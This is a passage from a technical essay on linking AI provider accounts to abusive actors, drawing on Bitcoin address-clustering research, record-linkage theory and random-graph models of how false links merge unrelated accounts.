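The ledger is also complete. Nakamoto pointed out that confirming a payment did not happen requires knowing about every payment that did. The change rule of Meiklejohn and colleagues depends on this completeness, because applying it requires knowing whether an address has ever appeared before. A provider can't make the equivalent check because it sees only the requests that reach its own models. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillation campaigns deliberately spread their work over several providers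 and platforms, and recommend that companies correlate activity across them. Two accounts that look unrelated at one provider may have an obvious link at another. Even for its own models, a provider sees only the input and output text, not the customer's tools or other software.

An analyst who thinks of a better rule today can apply it to Bitcoin transactions from 2011, because altering an old block would require redoing the computational work on every block since. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider keeps its logs for a limited time. Some business customers have "zero data retention" arrangements, under which the provider does not store the content of their requests. Deletion protects customers' privacy, but it can destroy evidence that a link is wrong.

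Some of the remaining records are only as reliable as the customer who supplied them. Every machine that relays a Bitcoin transaction can check its signatures, but when a platform tags its requests with end-user identifiers, the provider has to trust that the platform gave each person one identifier and didn't change it.

In other respects a provider knows far more than a blockchain analyst. Nakamoto contrasted Bitcoin with traditional banking, where the bank knows its customers' identities and limits what everyone else can see. Bitcoin publishes the transactions and relies on keeping their owners anonymous. Like a bank, an AI provider has billing details and sometimes a verified name, and it may also have the text of every request. A request for forty fake product reviews shows its purpose, whereas the record of Alice's payment of 0.9 bitcoin to address S doesn't show what she bought.

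A Bitcoin transaction is therefore good evidence of who controls the coins but poor evidence of why they moved. With a provider's logs, it is often easier to establish that accounts share a purpose than that they share a controller.

### A proxy network with many customers

A proxy network hides the people who use it, even when its operator doesn't intend to. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how information can leak between customers of services that relay requests to AI models. The same mechanism affects account linking. The relay checks each customer's key, then forwards the request with its own key, so the provider may see hundreds of people as one customer. None of the five open-source relay programs the researchers tested tied customers to separate upstream credentials by default.

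A relay that wanted to give each customer a separate workspace could also run out of workspaces. Anthropic limits an organisation to 100, so a relay with one organisation and 250 customers has to put some customers in the same workspace.

A proxy network is more like an exchange that holds its customers' coins than like a CoinJoin. Activity from different people appears together in all three, but a proxy operator controls all the accounts, while nobody controls all the inputs to a CoinJoin.

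The operator may spread one customer's requests across many accounts and mix many customers' requests in each account. Even an accurate grouping of accounts then can't separate the customers. The provider would have to fall back on grouping individual requests or conversations by how similar their content is.

Many of the customers have ordinary reasons for using a proxy network. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 academic papers that used "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that sell access through their own credentials and do not disclose how they reach the models. The papers used 17 of these services, and 116 of the papers had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in regions such as China, where providers restrict access. Other people use a proxy network without knowing it. For example, according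 to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude.

Wu and colleagues used a public list of almost 20,000 labelled addresses to keep exchanges and other services out of their clusters. A provider could make a similar list of resellers that identify themselves, but individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs. Eleven of the shadow APIs used open-source relay software, mostly one program and a derivative of it, so two with different operators could look technically alike.

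### A stolen key

If an API key is stolen, one account can have two unrelated users. A Bitcoin thief normally takes the coins, leaving the owner with nothing to spend, but the owner of a stolen API key can keep using it and may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. Anthropic describes a case in which an attacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

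Here the ranking of signals is almost reversed. The verified identity, payment card and administrator's login all point to the victim. Network addresses and prompts are usually much weaker evidence, but here they might distinguish the two users. For example, the company's normal requests might continue from its usual servers while requests of a different kind arrive from elsewhere. Stolen payment cards cause a similar problem. Two new accounts that use the same stolen card may well have the same controller, but that person isn't the cardholder.

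The link between the thief and the key also lasts only from the theft until the company or the provider cancels the key. It doesn't extend to the account's earlier activity or its other keys. Basic union-find stores no dates, so it would merge the company's whole history with the thief's other accounts. A provider that records the thief's link to only that key and period can cancel the key and leave the company's account open.

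### Identical prompts from strangers

AI agents usually send long standard instructions ahead of the user's request. Sun and colleagues collected 17 sets of these instructions from the public versions of three coding tools, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each began with between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens (words or pieces of words) that stay the same every time. Fifteen had no details that the software fills in at run time, such as the date or the user's working folder. In the other two, the first such detail came after more than 98% of the text.

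Two strangers who install the same tool can send pages of identical text, so a long match is very weak evidence that one actor controls both accounts. The number of unrelated accounts that send the same text is more useful. Bitcoin analysts have the same problem with default wallet settings.

An unusual value can be much better evidence. Ethereum wallets normally set fees in whole numbers of gwei, or billionths of an ether. Béres and colleagues found that a deposit into a mixing service, which pools people's coins to hide where they came from, used the same fee rate as a later withdrawal, exactly 5.130909091 gwei. They concluded that one person had made both transactions. An invented company name or a passage from an unpublished document could be equally distinctive in a prompt, so a provider would do better to exclude the public template and compare the remaining text.

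A shared harmful template, like a harmless one, is limited evidence that accounts belong to a single actor. Anthropic notes that public hacking frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the tooling that organised attackers use. Twenty accounts that run PentAGI may belong to twenty people with different targets, and some may be testing their own systems. These people have at most similar purposes, whereas a campaign requires a common one. A lack of shared wording is not evidence that accounts are independent either, since language models have made textual overlap a less reliable sign of coordination, according to *TeleTwin*.

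### Five accounts

Suppose a provider is investigating adverts for Halden Crest, an investment fund that does not exist. Account 1 has asked the model to write hundreds of these adverts. The provider then finds connections between Account 1 and four other accounts.

| Accounts | Evidence | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One administrator signs in to both from the same device, and both write Halden Crest adverts | Same controller and same campaign |
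| 2 and 3 | Both use one payment card; account 3 does a bakery's bookkeeping from another city | None of the three, only a shared payer |
| 1 and 4 | Account 4 carries requests on many unrelated subjects, and a few ask for Halden Crest adverts | Same campaign, for those few requests only |
| 4 and 5 | Both connect from one server, and conversations that start on account 4 continue on account 5 | Same intermediary, and probably same controller (a reseller) |
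| 1 and 5 | Both send the same long opening from a public coding tool and are busy at the same hours | None |

Accounts 1 and 2 advertise the same imaginary fund, which supports the credential evidence. The shared fund makes it hard to believe that the administrator is a contractor with two clients, though that remains possible.

Accounts 2 and 3 could share a card for several reasons. For example, the person behind account 2 may pay for a relative's bakery or may have stolen the baker's card. If the administrator of accounts 1 and 2 also signed in to account 3, that would be much stronger evidence that one actor controls all three, although the bookkeeping would still not be part of the campaign.

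Account 4 needs more care, because the name Halden Crest alone proves little. Someone who has received one of the fund's adverts might also mention the name when asking the model whether the fund is genuine. The provider can rule this out by reading the requests, which ask for new adverts. If they also arrived before the first advert appeared in public, whoever sent them knew about the scheme in advance. That could be the person behind account 1 or an accomplice, and account 4's registration details can't show which, because they describe the reseller.

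Accounts 4 and 5 share a server, which by itself would show only a common intermediary. The two accounts could still have different controllers if the reseller's customers had supplied their own keys. But conversations move between the accounts, which makes separate control unlikely, since customers would hardly pay for strangers' conversations to run on their keys.

If the provider stored all these connections as "linked", union-find would put the five accounts into one cluster. Banning the cluster would close the bakery's account and cut off everyone who uses the reseller. With the three claims recorded separately, the evidence supports banning accounts 1 and 2 and blocking the advert requests through account 4. Whether the reseller has broken the provider's terms is a separate question, and there is no case against the bakery.

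## Why small linking errors can join many unrelated accounts

In the Halden Crest example, union-find put a bakery in the same cluster as a fraudster because of one shared payment card. An investigator can notice that error among five accounts. But a provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare, so even a very accurate signal can produce more false links than true ones. Union-find can then merge unrelated accounts into one cluster through those false links.

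### How rare a true link is

Suppose one actor controls 1,000 of a provider's million accounts and every other customer has one. The million accounts form 499,999,500,000 pairs, and the actor's accounts form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 of them. Only about one pair in a million consists of two accounts controlled by the same person or group.

The provider checks which accounts connect from the same network address. Suppose half of the actor's 499,500 pairs of accounts share one, as do one in 20,000 of the 500 billion unrelated pairs. A shared address is then 0.5 / 0.00005 = 10,000 times more likely for a pair with one controller than for an unrelated pair. But the check produces about 250,000 true matches and 25 million false ones, so only about 1% of the matches are true.

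Suppose the provider also compares device signatures (technical details of the machine that sends the requests), and that these are as strong a signal as the address and independent of it. Half of the true matches pass the extra check, leaving about 125,000. One in 20,000 of the false matches passes, leaving 1,250. About 99% of the remaining matches are true. But the provider directly finds only a quarter of the actor's pairs and has to reach the rest by chaining links.

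*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) turned this reasoning into a general method for matching records about people. The method gives each comparison a weight, the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is for a matched pair than for an unmatched one. With base-10 logarithms, the shared address and the shared device each have a weight of 4. The base rate of one in a million starts every pair at −6. The address alone brings the total to −2, or odds of 1 to 100, and adding the device brings it to +2, or 100 to 1. Disagreements lower the total, and missing information leaves it unchanged. The method classifies pairs with high totals as links, pairs with low totals as non-links, and those in between as "possible links" for a person to check.

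The starting odds depend on how the provider chose the two accounts to compare. If it already knows that one account belongs to the actor, 999 of the other 999,999 accounts do too, so the odds start at 1 to 1,000. A search for accounts that share the known account's network address would return about 500 true matches and 50 false ones, so 91% of the matches would be correct. If the actor had only five accounts, the same search would return about two true matches and still return 50 false ones.

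### When two signals come from one proxy

Multiplying the two signals assumed that they were independent. Fellegi and Sunter explain that, for two records belonging to different people, independence means an accidental match on name does not make an accidental match on address more likely.

A proxy server breaks this assumption. Suppose 7,071 customers, each with their own account, send their requests through one such server. They form about 25 million pairs, enough to account for every false match in the example. The provider sees the server's network address on all of their requests and may also see the server's device signature. If it does, accounts behind the server that match on address also match on device, including any that belong to the actor. The device match then adds no information, and the chance of a true link stays at about 1%.

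Partial dependence is almost as damaging. If one in ten of the accidental address matches also match on device, compared with half of the actor's, a device match multiplies the odds of a true link by only five. That raises them from 1:100 to 1:20, a probability of about 5%. An analyst who treated the signals as independent would report 99%.

In *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, Binette and Steorts (2020) review decades of work on this problem and note that the independence assumptions usually fail in practice. One comparison they cite found that modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the attributes distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. Calculated error rates have been so unreliable that staff set thresholds for the 1990 US census by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

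### How false links join up

Union-find treats links as transitive, so if A is linked to B and B to C, it puts A and C in the same cluster. Shared control is transitive as long as each account has one controller, but evidence of shared control is not. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three restaurant records, all named Sakura Sushi. One has a Portland address, one has a Seattle address, and one has only the name. The name-only record matches each of the others because nothing in it conflicts with them. Chaining the two matches puts the Portland and Seattle records in one cluster, although no one has compared them with each other. A new account with little history could link unrelated accounts in the same way.

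Random-graph theory helps estimate how far such chains can spread. Suppose a million accounts all have different controllers, and the provider wrongly links each pair with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The provider would make about 500,000 false links. Each link joins two accounts, so the average account would have one false link.

Let c be the average number of false links per account and S the share of accounts in one giant cluster. Brooks (2023), in *A tutorial on networks in social systems*, derives S by asking how an account can stay out of that cluster. For each of the other n − 1 accounts, either there is no link to it, or there is a link but that account is also outside. If p is the chance of a link, then

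1 − S = (1 − pS)^(n−1)

Since p = c/(n − 1), the right-hand side is close to e^(−cS) when n is large, which gives

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. Near zero, the right-hand side grows c times as fast as S, so a positive solution exists only if c is greater than 1. At c = 1.5 the solution is about 0.58.

The table applies this to a million accounts. The first two cluster sizes are rough estimates from formulas in *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019).

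| False links per million pairs | Total false links | Average per account | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 0.5 | Dozens of accounts |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1 | On the order of 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 1.1 | 176,000 |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 1.5 | 583,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 797,000 |

A small increase in the error rate can therefore join most of the customers into one cluster. Adding a signal can have the same effect. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites an earlier warning that when analysts combine several rounds of matching by transitivity, a false match in one round can spread through the others. Suppose payment cards, devices and network addresses each produce an average of 0.4 false links per account. No single signal would create a giant cluster, but together they produce an average of 1.2 false links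 per account, which is enough to join 31% of the accounts.

The average number of false links per account also grows with the number of accounts. With the same error rate of one in a million per pair, a provider with 100,000 accounts would average 0.1 false links per account. If it grew to two million accounts without changing its method, it would average two.

A false-link rate below the threshold can still harm people. At one false link per ten million pairs, a million single accounts would form only tiny clusters. But if an actor has 1,000 correctly linked accounts, each one could be falsely linked to any of the million, and about 100 innocent accounts would join that actor's cluster directly.

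### Real errors gather around hubs

False links between accounts concentrate where many people share something, such as an office network or a proxy server. This concentration can limit the damage or make it worse.

The 25 million false matches on network address would average 50 per account. They would join almost all the accounts into one group if they were scattered at random, but only 7,071 if they all came from a single proxy server.

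When hubs overlap, a linking error can join the accounts of many hubs into one cluster. Suppose there are 1,000 offices with 200 accounts each, and a provider wrongly treats each office as one actor. If 750 people each connect from two offices chosen at random, the average office has 1.5 links to others. By the same equation, about 58% of the offices, with about 116,000 accounts, then end up in one cluster.

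*Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, by Newman, Strogatz and Watts, gives a threshold for networks in which some members have many more links than others. A giant cluster forms when the average squared number of links is more than twice the average number. Squaring gives heavily linked accounts much more weight. Suppose 1% of accounts have 20 false links each, 30% have one and the rest have none. The average is only 0.5 links per account, half the usual threshold, but the average square is 4.3, far more than twice the average. The paper's equations put 13% of all accounts in the giant cluster.

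Their model sets how many links each account has but still places those links at random. For data such as film casts, they recommend including the films in the network, because only linking actors who have appeared together discards information. Similarly, a provider that stores the shared office network as its own item can see that all 19,900 links among 200 accounts come from that one network.

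Pavani and colleagues measured how chaining affects real matching problems, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. On a set of five million records, chaining reduced the score from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values joined unrelated records. On a small set of bibliographic records, chaining raised the score from 0.321 to 0.885 by reuniting records that belonged together. A provider that avoided chaining altogether could therefore miss many true links.

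Their results don't quite support their conclusion that chaining is safe when a method's initial precision is above 0.9. On a set of geographical records, chaining reduced precision from 0.994 to 0.720. The random-graph model suggests that a cutoff based on precision is unreliable because the effect of chaining depends on how many false links each record has and where they lead.

### Remedies and their costs

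Fellegi and Sunter's method gives agreement on a rare name more weight than agreement on a common one. If reporting errors are small, two accounts run by the same actor are about 1/f times as likely as two unrelated accounts to share a value held by a fraction f of the population. If the weight is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, then in a population of a million accounts, sharing a card used by four of them gets a weight of 5.4, while sharing a network address used by 10,000 gets a weight of 2.

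This makes links through offices and proxies much weaker, but it also weakens the links between a large abuser's accounts. If the actor with 1,000 accounts pays for them all with one card, that card is common enough to get a weight of only 3, less than the card of the family of four. The provider still has to judge whether a common value is shared by many people or used by one actor with many accounts.

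Correlation clustering looks for the grouping that agrees with as many pairwise judgments as possible, counting both links inside clusters and missing links between them. Suppose there are two groups of five accounts, with every pair inside each group linked and one false link between the groups. Putting all ten accounts in one cluster agrees with 21 of the 45 pairwise judgments. Keeping the groups apart agrees with 44, so the method cuts the false link.

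Choosing the grouping that agrees with the most pairwise judgments can also cut true links. Suppose someone replaces a card or device from time to time, so that account A is linked to B, B to C and C to D, with no other links. Putting all four accounts in one cluster agrees with three of the six judgments, while {A, B} and {C, D} agree with five, so the method splits one person's accounts into two clusters. Finding the best grouping is also computationally intractable for large datasets, and Binette and Steorts note that analysts use approximations instead.

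Other algorithms also use the pattern of links around each record. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) tested eleven clustering methods, including simple chaining, on three synthetic datasets and on South African HIV laboratory records. The best reduced linkage error by up to 66% compared with chaining, mostly by finding missed links. On the laboratory records, the best method cut the rate of missed links by 58% but that of false links by only 17.5%, which is less encouraging for a provider worried about wrongly linking innocent users. The patients were also not trying to avoid being linked.

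Several of these methods must be tuned on records with known owners, which a provider may not have. Label propagation doesn't need such records, and it gave the same result for 95.3% of clusters across five runs. The other methods varied less, but any variation is a problem if the random order in which a computer processes the data can determine whether an account is closed.

**Limits on merging.** Before joining two clusters, Pavani and colleagues choose up to three representative records from each and compare every representative of one cluster with every representative of the other. One clear conflict or low score blocks the merge. This raised the F1 score on the geographical records to 0.972 and prevented the failure on the five million records. But it could not make up for a weak matching method. On a set of music records where only about half of the initial links were right, F1 still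 fell from 0.540 to 0.277.

*TransClean* (2025) uses a related check to find false links after they have formed. It tests whether the matches that a chain implies are consistent with the method's own judgments. Möser and Narayanan built merge limits into union-find for Bitcoin and accepted that these limits would block some valid merges. A provider would also find it difficult to choose what counts as a conflict. If it treated two different verified names as a conflict, an actor who recruits other people to open accounts would benefit, because the rule would keep those accounts apart.

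A provider can store a probability or distance for every merge and decide later which merges to keep. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026) do this in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* by building a tree of merges inside each existing cluster. The height of a merge reflects how different the two parts are, and an analyst can flag any merge above a chosen height as suspicious. But they trained their model to agree with clusters from the ordinary rules, so it may learn some of the mistakes it is meant to find.

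Bayesian methods estimate the probability of whole groupings. If an account appears with a known abuser in 970 of 1,000 sampled groupings, the estimated chance that they belong together is 97%. Binette and Steorts favour this approach because later analysis can take the uncertainty into account, but they acknowledge that it requires a lot of computation. The probabilities can also be wrong if the method falsely assumes independence.

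### Choosing a threshold for each action

If a provider estimates the probability of each link, it can use different cutoffs for different purposes. Tepping's *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968) proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. In an example based on a magazine publisher's subscription files, a false link cost $6.01 and a missed one $2.59. The best policy was to link two records outright only when the chance of a match exceeded 92%, and to reject the link when it was below 19%. In between, the publisher would provisionally treat the records as linked or separate while it looked for more information.

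A provider could use the same calculation. The losses in this table are invented and in arbitrary units, and the example treats the listed actions as the only ones available.

| Action | Cost if the account is abusive | Cost if it is innocent | Cheapest when the chance of abuse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | Below 1.2% |
| Review more closely | 20 | 1 | 1.2% to 47% |
| Limit use and ask for verification | 10 | 10 | 47% to 99% |
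| Ban | 0 | 1,000 | Above 99% |

For instance, limiting use carries a loss of 10 whichever way the case turns out, while a ban has an expected loss of 1,000 times the chance of innocence. The ban has the lower expected loss only when that chance is below 1%. With these losses, the match on network address alone, which has a 1% chance of being a true link, doesn't justify even a review. Matches on both address and device only just justify a ban, and only if the two are independent.

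Tepping admitted that how serious an error is often depends on judgment, and allowed this to differ between types of record. A wrongful ban might inconvenience someone trying a free account but seriously harm a company whose product runs on the model. Closer review also takes up limited staff time and may expose private prompts to a reviewer.

Which error does more harm also depends on how an organisation uses the result. Binette and Steorts describe a rule in the US state of Georgia that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly. A missed link caused by a typing error could put a person's registration on hold, and the state cancelled about 670,000 registrations in 2017 as a result.

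Banning a whole cluster needs a separate calculation, because the evidence against all its accounts may depend on the same link. Suppose a provider is certain that an abuser controls 500 accounts and that another 500 share a controller, and is 99.5% confident in the one link between the two groups. Each account in the second group passes the threshold for a ban, but there is a one-in-200 chance that all 500 are innocent. With independent evidence of the same strength for each account, the provider would expect to ban two or three innocent customers and would almost never ban hundreds.

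The average number of wrongful bans is the same in both cases. But with the single link, one reviewer can protect all 500 customers by checking it, so a provider has a much stronger reason to check before banning the cluster than before banning any one account in it.

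## Tests of address clustering against known owners

A provider can choose sensible thresholds only if it knows how often its links are wrong, and blockchain analysts need to know the same about their clusters. Since 2015, researchers have obtained lists of address owners from a software flaw, an analytics company, police seizures and, most recently, reports that crypto companies must file in Europe. Each list covers some kinds of owner and omits others, so a rule can score well on one list and badly on another.

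### Wallets that leaked their addresses

In his 2015 master's thesis, *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin*, Jonas Nick used a flaw in a lightweight wallet program to collect the addresses of 37,585 wallets. Lightweight wallet programs don't store the whole blockchain. They request the user's transactions from other computers, using a filter that also matches some other people's addresses to hide which ones are the user's. Because of the flaw, a computer that received these filters could largely work out the real addresses.

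The thesis measured what share of a wallet's addresses an outsider could find from one of them. The average was 68.59% with the common-input rule alone, and adding more sophisticated rules raised it. Later papers quote slightly higher figures for the common-input rule, such as the 69.34% in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019).

This average gives every wallet equal weight, whether it has five addresses or five thousand. That suits a study of ordinary users' privacy, but the sample reveals little about exchanges or other large services, which don't run on lightweight wallets. The scoring also treats each wallet as a separate owner, so a correct link between two wallets owned by the same person would count as a mistake. Nick also had to correct the scores for errors in the captured data.

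### Why the common-input rule works, and the Mt. Gox supercluster

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, by Harrigan and Fretter, tries to explain results like Nick's. It examines the shape of the clusters that the common-input rule produced over Bitcoin's first seven years, but has no list of owners to test them against.

Harrigan and Fretter attribute the rule's success partly to people's habits of reusing addresses and combining coins unnecessarily. They give two other reasons, one of which is that many big services form very large clusters, or "super-clusters". They counted 1,955 clusters with between 1,000 and 10 million addresses. These contained 16% of all addresses and accounted for 23% of transaction outputs and 18% of inputs. An analyst who knows who owns these clusters can therefore identify at least one party in a large share of Bitcoin's transactions.

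The other reason is that clusters usually grow slowly. In the last 30 million transactions of the study, at least 99% of the increases in cluster size came from adding a single address. Two large clusters rarely merged, so an analyst's earlier conclusions usually still held when new data was added.

Mt. Gox was the main exception. Its cluster had more than 10 million addresses, and some of them belonged to its customers. For a time, the exchange let customers import private keys directly from their own wallets. Suppose Erin imported the key to one of her addresses, and Mt. Gox then spent the coins there together with its own. The common-input rule would add that address to the exchange's cluster, along with every other address she had ever combined with it in a transaction. The exchange held all the keys for its own transaction, but it did not control the rest of Erin's wallet.

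Harrigan and Fretter suggest treating unusually large merges as a warning sign. They took the 0.01% of transactions that caused the largest increases in cluster size during the lifetime of Mt. Gox, and found that most spent the exchange's coins. An AI provider could apply the same check without knowing any owners, by sending a link to a reviewer whenever it would join two clusters that are already large. The check would miss a false link that adds one innocent account to a large cluster, because that looks like normal growth.

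### Thirty-five million payments with known change

Möser and Narayanan tested change rules on a much larger scale. They used payments whose change output was known because the payer had later spent the change together with coins from an older address, as Alice might do with her coins at C.

They began with 53.41 million two-output payments and removed those that were likely to mislead. For example, they dropped 15.17 million in which the change address was already recognisable at the time of payment. The gambling service SatoshiDice alone made 5.77 million payments with 50 change addresses. They also excluded payments from the Mt. Gox supercluster. This left 35.26 million payments from 3.6 million clusters.

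Such a test depends on the common-input rule being right, so an undetected CoinJoin could mislabel a payment's change in the test set. The test also leaves out owners careful enough never to reveal their change and over-represents people who combine their addresses. In the test set, 38.9% of payments had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of the payments whose change was still unknown.

Most of the 26 rules made few mistakes, but typically identified the change in only 10 to 30% of payments. Möser and Narayanan combined the rules using a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. The model found 82% of the change outputs while mistaking 0.06% of payment outputs for change. A vote among the rules found about 39% at the same false positive rate.

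The model did less well on payments between known services. One standard measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen change output above a randomly chosen payment output. This was 99.86% on the original test data, 99.6% on 11,196 ransomware payments, and 97.6% on 268,774 payments between labelled services. The chance of getting the order wrong was therefore about 17 times as high for payments between services (2.4%) as on the original test data (0.14%). Mistakes on payments between services are also the most damaging, because they can merge two very large clusters.

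### A strict threshold and a collapse

Möser and Narayanan then applied the model to 310 million payments with unknown change. They accepted an output as change only if the model gave it a probability of at least 99%, which corresponded to a false positive rate of 0.044% on the test data. If that rate held for the new payments, more than 130,000 of the 155.56 million outputs labelled as change were payments to someone else.

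Those errors caused ordinary union-find to produce a supercluster of 223.9 million addresses, which had absorbed the old Mt. Gox supercluster. It contained 113 of the 273 clusters that the researchers could label as particular exchanges, gambling sites and other services. A simple version of the new-address rule, without the manual precautions that Meiklejohn and colleagues recommend, put 177 of the labelled clusters into a supercluster of 298.4 million addresses.

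The remedy was to look for evidence that two clusters have different owners. If the model estimates less than a 1% chance that an output is change, the transaction is very probably a payment from one party to another, so the algorithm blocks any merge between the sender's and recipient's clusters. Two exchanges whose customers constantly send each other money will have many such payments between them, so one misjudged output can no longer join their clusters.

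These constraints blocked 413,608 merges and left the Mt. Gox cluster with 14.5 million addresses, only 10% more than before the model added any change addresses. The researchers also tried looser thresholds for accepting an output as change.

| False positive rate on test data | Constraints | Errors among the 273 labelled clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.044% | No | 113 clusters in one supercluster |
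| 0.044% | Yes | 7 wrong merges |
| 0.1% | Yes | 12 wrong merges |
| 1% | Yes | 60 wrong merges |

Even with the constraints in place, a false positive rate of 1% caused dozens of wrong merges among fewer than 300 known services, though that rate would be excellent in many other uses of machine learning.

The labelled clusters are mostly well-known businesses, so they can't show whether smaller clusters were merged correctly. The largest cluster in the constrained version has 40.5 million addresses and was formed mainly from small clusters, including 9.4 million with only one transaction each. Clusters that small have few payments between them, so the algorithm has little evidence for keeping them apart.

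An investigator who leaves out change links altogether would also miss some money. The estimated flow from 15 darknet markets to exchanges was 823,839 bitcoins with the common-input rule alone and 937,330 bitcoins, or 13.8% more, with the constrained clusters.

An AI provider would find the constraints hard to copy. A payment between two addresses is evidence that they have different owners, and the blockchain records many payments. AI accounts normally don't interact with each other, so a provider's records contain many possible reasons to link two accounts but very few direct signs that they are separate.

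### Recognising a bad cluster

Kappos and colleagues tried to judge whole clusters formed by the common-input rule. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis to governments and businesses, gave them 241 addresses from clusters it had verified by hand, usually by asking the service that owned them. It also gave them 20,016 CoinJoins, which produce false clusters under the common-input rule.

At first, the true clusters were much larger than the false ones, and some had stopped operating before any of the false ones began. A model could have separated the two groups by size or age without learning anything about ownership. The researchers therefore removed very small clusters, the 108 largest true clusters and clusters from the wrong period. This left 60 true and 60 false clusters, none with more than 3,415 addresses.

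They trained a random forest on features such as the share of a cluster's transactions that used SegWit and compared it with an existing CoinJoin detector.

| Method | False clusters caught | True clusters wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 54 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 89.2% |
| CoinJoin detector | 48 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 87.5% |

The accuracies are almost the same, but the random forest missed half as many false clusters and rejected more than twice as many true ones. Kappos and colleagues prefer the random forest because an investigator who trusts a false cluster may draw wrong conclusions about innocent people.

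Half of the clusters in this test were false by design. If only 1% of 10,000 clusters were false, the random forest would, at the same error rates, flag 90 of the 100 false clusters and 1,155 of the 9,900 true ones. Only about 7% of its warnings would be right. The warnings could still help in choosing which clusters to inspect, but a warning alone would be poor evidence that a cluster was false. The test also contains only one type of false merge, so it doesn't show whether the model would detect a cluster like Mt. Gox's.

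The same researchers also tested their method of following peel chains by identifying the change at each step. Its false discovery rate, the share of outputs labelled as change that were not change, was 0.02%, compared with 12.7% for the next-best rule. If errors were independent, someone using the new method would have about a 98% chance of following 100 steps correctly, compared with a 26% chance of following just ten steps with the next-best rule.

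The 0.02% is a false discovery rate and Möser and Narayanan's 0.044% is a false positive rate, so they cannot be compared directly. A false discovery rate is the share of outputs labelled as change that are really payments, while a false positive rate is the share of real payment outputs that are labelled as change. Möser and Narayanan's model labelled change in about half of the transactions it examined, so its 0.044% would correspond to a false discovery rate of nearly 0.1%. The two studies also used different data. None of the clusters from Chainalysis represented individual users, and services that pay people by automated script follow more regular patterns, which a method can recognise more easily.

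### Where to split a suspicious cluster

A classifier that rejects a whole cluster doesn't show which addresses to separate. In September 2026, Schnoering and colleagues proposed graph neural networks as a solution. These models describe each item in a network using information from its neighbours.

Their model represents each address as a point, based on the address's own transactions and those around it. Each training example contains one address, a second from the same cluster and several from other clusters, and the model learns to place the first two close together and the others further away. The distances between points set the heights of the merges in the researchers' tree, and the researchers propose splitting a cluster at any merge above a chosen height.

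The paper shows that grouping addresses by a distance cutoff would recover the true owners perfectly if addresses with the same owner were always closer together than addresses with different owners. For example, if addresses with the same owner were never more than 0.2 apart and addresses with different owners were never less than 0.5 apart, any cutoff between those values would work. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a guarantee for real Bitcoin data.

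Real owners could easily break the condition. Someone who saves with one wallet and shops with another may look like two people, while two customers of the same wallet company may look like one person. The model also learns from clusters made by the ordinary rules, including wrong merges, so it can expose a wrong merge only if the different owners' transactions look too different for it to place them together. A large distance is therefore a reason to inspect a merge, but a small one doesn't confirm that the merge was right.

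### Records from seized services

Police seizures can provide lists of addresses that a service never meant to reveal. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) used records from three seized illegal services to test the labels that Chainalysis sells. The services were BestMixer, a coin mixer, and two darknet markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market.

Fewer than 0.5% of Chainalysis's results were false positives, but accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, which Lubbertsen and colleagues describe as a reliable lower bound. An investigator could therefore be fairly confident in what Chainalysis attributed to these services, but could not assume that it had found everything. Coverage also changed over time and depended heavily on whether the company had identified certain key addresses.

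These results are for a commercial product that combines clustering rules with the company's own labels and investigations, so they don't measure the accuracy of any one rule. Three services are also a small sample, and the company may have studied them more closely than most because the police were interested in them. When the researchers included a second analytics company, they found the results hard to generalise.

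### What European services reported

In July 2026, Müller and colleagues published the most demanding test of the common-input rule. They obtained lists of addresses from European crypto companies, which were legally required to report them. Unlike Möser and Narayanan's answer key, these lists don't depend on any clustering rule. Because the companies control the addresses, the lists can include ones that no analyst had connected with a service.

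Müller and colleagues scored the rule with nine established metrics. When they counted only reported addresses, no cluster combined addresses from two reporting services, and the rule linked 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same service. When they scored the full clusters, including unreported addresses, precision was only 0.36 and recall 0.44.

An invented example shows how the same clusters can produce both sets of results. Three services, North, South and West, report 120 addresses between them. In the table, an address is "scattered" if its cluster contains no other reported address. For each service, the last three columns describe the cluster that contains the most of its addresses. West's ten clusters tie, so the columns could describe any one of them.

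| Service | Reported addresses | How the rule groups them | Same-service pairs found | Unreported addresses in its main cluster | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 85 together, 15 scattered | 3,570 of 4,950 | 15 | 85% | 85% |
| South | 10 | 5 together, 5 scattered | 10 of 45 | 95 | 5% | 50% |
| West | 10 | All scattered | 0 of 45 | 9 | 10% | 10% |

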